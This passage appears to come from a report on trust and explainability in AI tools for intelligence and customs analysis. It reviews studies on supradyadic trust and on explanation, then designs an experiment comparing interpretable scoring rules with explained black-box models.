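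In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) reexamined the same incidents from 29 people and found 27 instances in which other people's dealings with a system had affected someone's trust in it.

| Stage | Instances | What affected trust |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | 17 | Whether users or experts helped to design the system (10); who labelled or selected its data, and how carefully (7) |
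| During use | 7 | Confirmation from people who weren't using the system (4); whether colleagues could spot its errors (2); technical help nearby (1) |
| After use | 3 | How colleagues used the results (2); whether users could report problems (1) |

In one incident, analysts labelling the training data could not record how confident they were or answer "I don't know". A scoring rule trained on those labels would be easy to read, but nobody could tell from its points that some labels were guesses. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a report from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), similarly argues in its foreword that bias, robustness and the validation of sources matter as much for AI as for traditional intelligence.

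Interpretable models would help more with the most common concern in the table, because users who can't program can still help choose the items on a form. They would help less in the two cases where colleagues had come to depend on a system and lost the expertise to notice its mistakes, because an analyst has to know something about smuggling, for example, to see that a rule about smugglers is out of date.

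Baber, McCormick and Apperley (2021) take a similar view of explanation in *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis*, written for CREST, a research centre that the UK's security and intelligence agencies partly fund. They treat an explanation as an agreement between two parties about which features of a situation are relevant, so whether it succeeds depends on what both already know. A list of points that satisfies an experienced customs officer may mean little to a recruit. CREST's *Why AI Systems Need to Explain Themselves* adds that an explanation should cover why a system reached a decision and what follows from it, as well as the algorithm and the data.

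Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Alexander Babuta studied the same problem for the Alan Turing Institute in 2022. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence* reports that they consulted stakeholders and concluded that machine learning could help analysts sift and prioritise material, but that how analysts handle its output depends heavily on context. It also reports their concern that technical explanations tend to focus on mathematics. Both a table of SHAP values and a logistic formula have this fault, even though the formula is an interpretable model.

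Analysts say they want to understand their tools. *Requirements Elicitation for Memory Preserving User Interfaces* found them open to working with AI as a teammate if they could see the relevant information and understand the AI's reasoning. Current post-hoc explanations may not meet that need. Cyber security experts who assessed several methods for Bhusal and colleagues found them hard to use and a poor match for what experts know, though these experts did not work on intelligence analysis.

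### An experiment with trained analysts

None of the three user experiments compared people using an interpretable model with people using an explained black box on the same cases. A customs service could run that comparison with its own analysts, using files on travellers whom officers had picked at random and searched thoroughly. The organisers would know who had been smuggling, and could include more smugglers than usual so that each analyst saw some. They would assign analysts at random to four groups.

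| Model | What analysts see besides the score |
|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Items and points |
| Same scoring rule | Nothing |
| Black box | Nothing |
| Same black box | Post-hoc explanation |

Every group would also receive its model's past error rates. Comparing analysts' performance with the scoring rule visible and hidden would show whether readability helped them, and comparing the hidden rule with the unexplained black box would show whether the black box's extra accuracy did. In practice, the agency would usually choose between the visible rule and the explained black box.

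Each analyst would judge 100 files, ten of which would contain a planted error that distorted both models' scores by a similar amount. Some of the ten would list a payment made by someone else with the same name. Others would include a note, outside the models' data, that gave an innocent reason for a suspicious route or reported that smugglers had changed their methods. At ten minutes a file, the work would take each analyst about 17 hours.

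The organisers would measure the four outcomes separately:

- For understanding, analysts would predict how a score would change if the traveller had paid by card.
- For trust, the organisers would count how often analysts followed the model when it was right and when it was wrong.
- For error detection, they would count the planted errors that analysts reported, along with any false reports.
- For decision accuracy, each analyst would choose 20 travellers to search, and the organisers would count the smugglers among them.

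Finding enough analysts would be difficult. Each group would need about 350 independent judgements to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 40 per cent in the share of planted errors caught, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Ten judgements by one analyst aren't independent, because some analysts are more alert than others. If that doubles the number of judgements needed, each group requires about 70 analysts, or 280 across the four groups. The trial of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses described earlier had 50, so several agencies might have to take part.

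A separate test could measure what people gain from reading a model before anyone uses it. The organisers would build a fault into both models, for example by mislabelling card payments as cash in part of the training data. Several teams would spend an afternoon with the scoring rule, and several others would spend the same time with the black box and its explanations, running the model as often as they liked. Each team would write down which travellers its model was likely to misjudge, and the organisers would check those predictions against later searches. Each model would need several teams because one unusually observant reviewer could otherwise determine the result.
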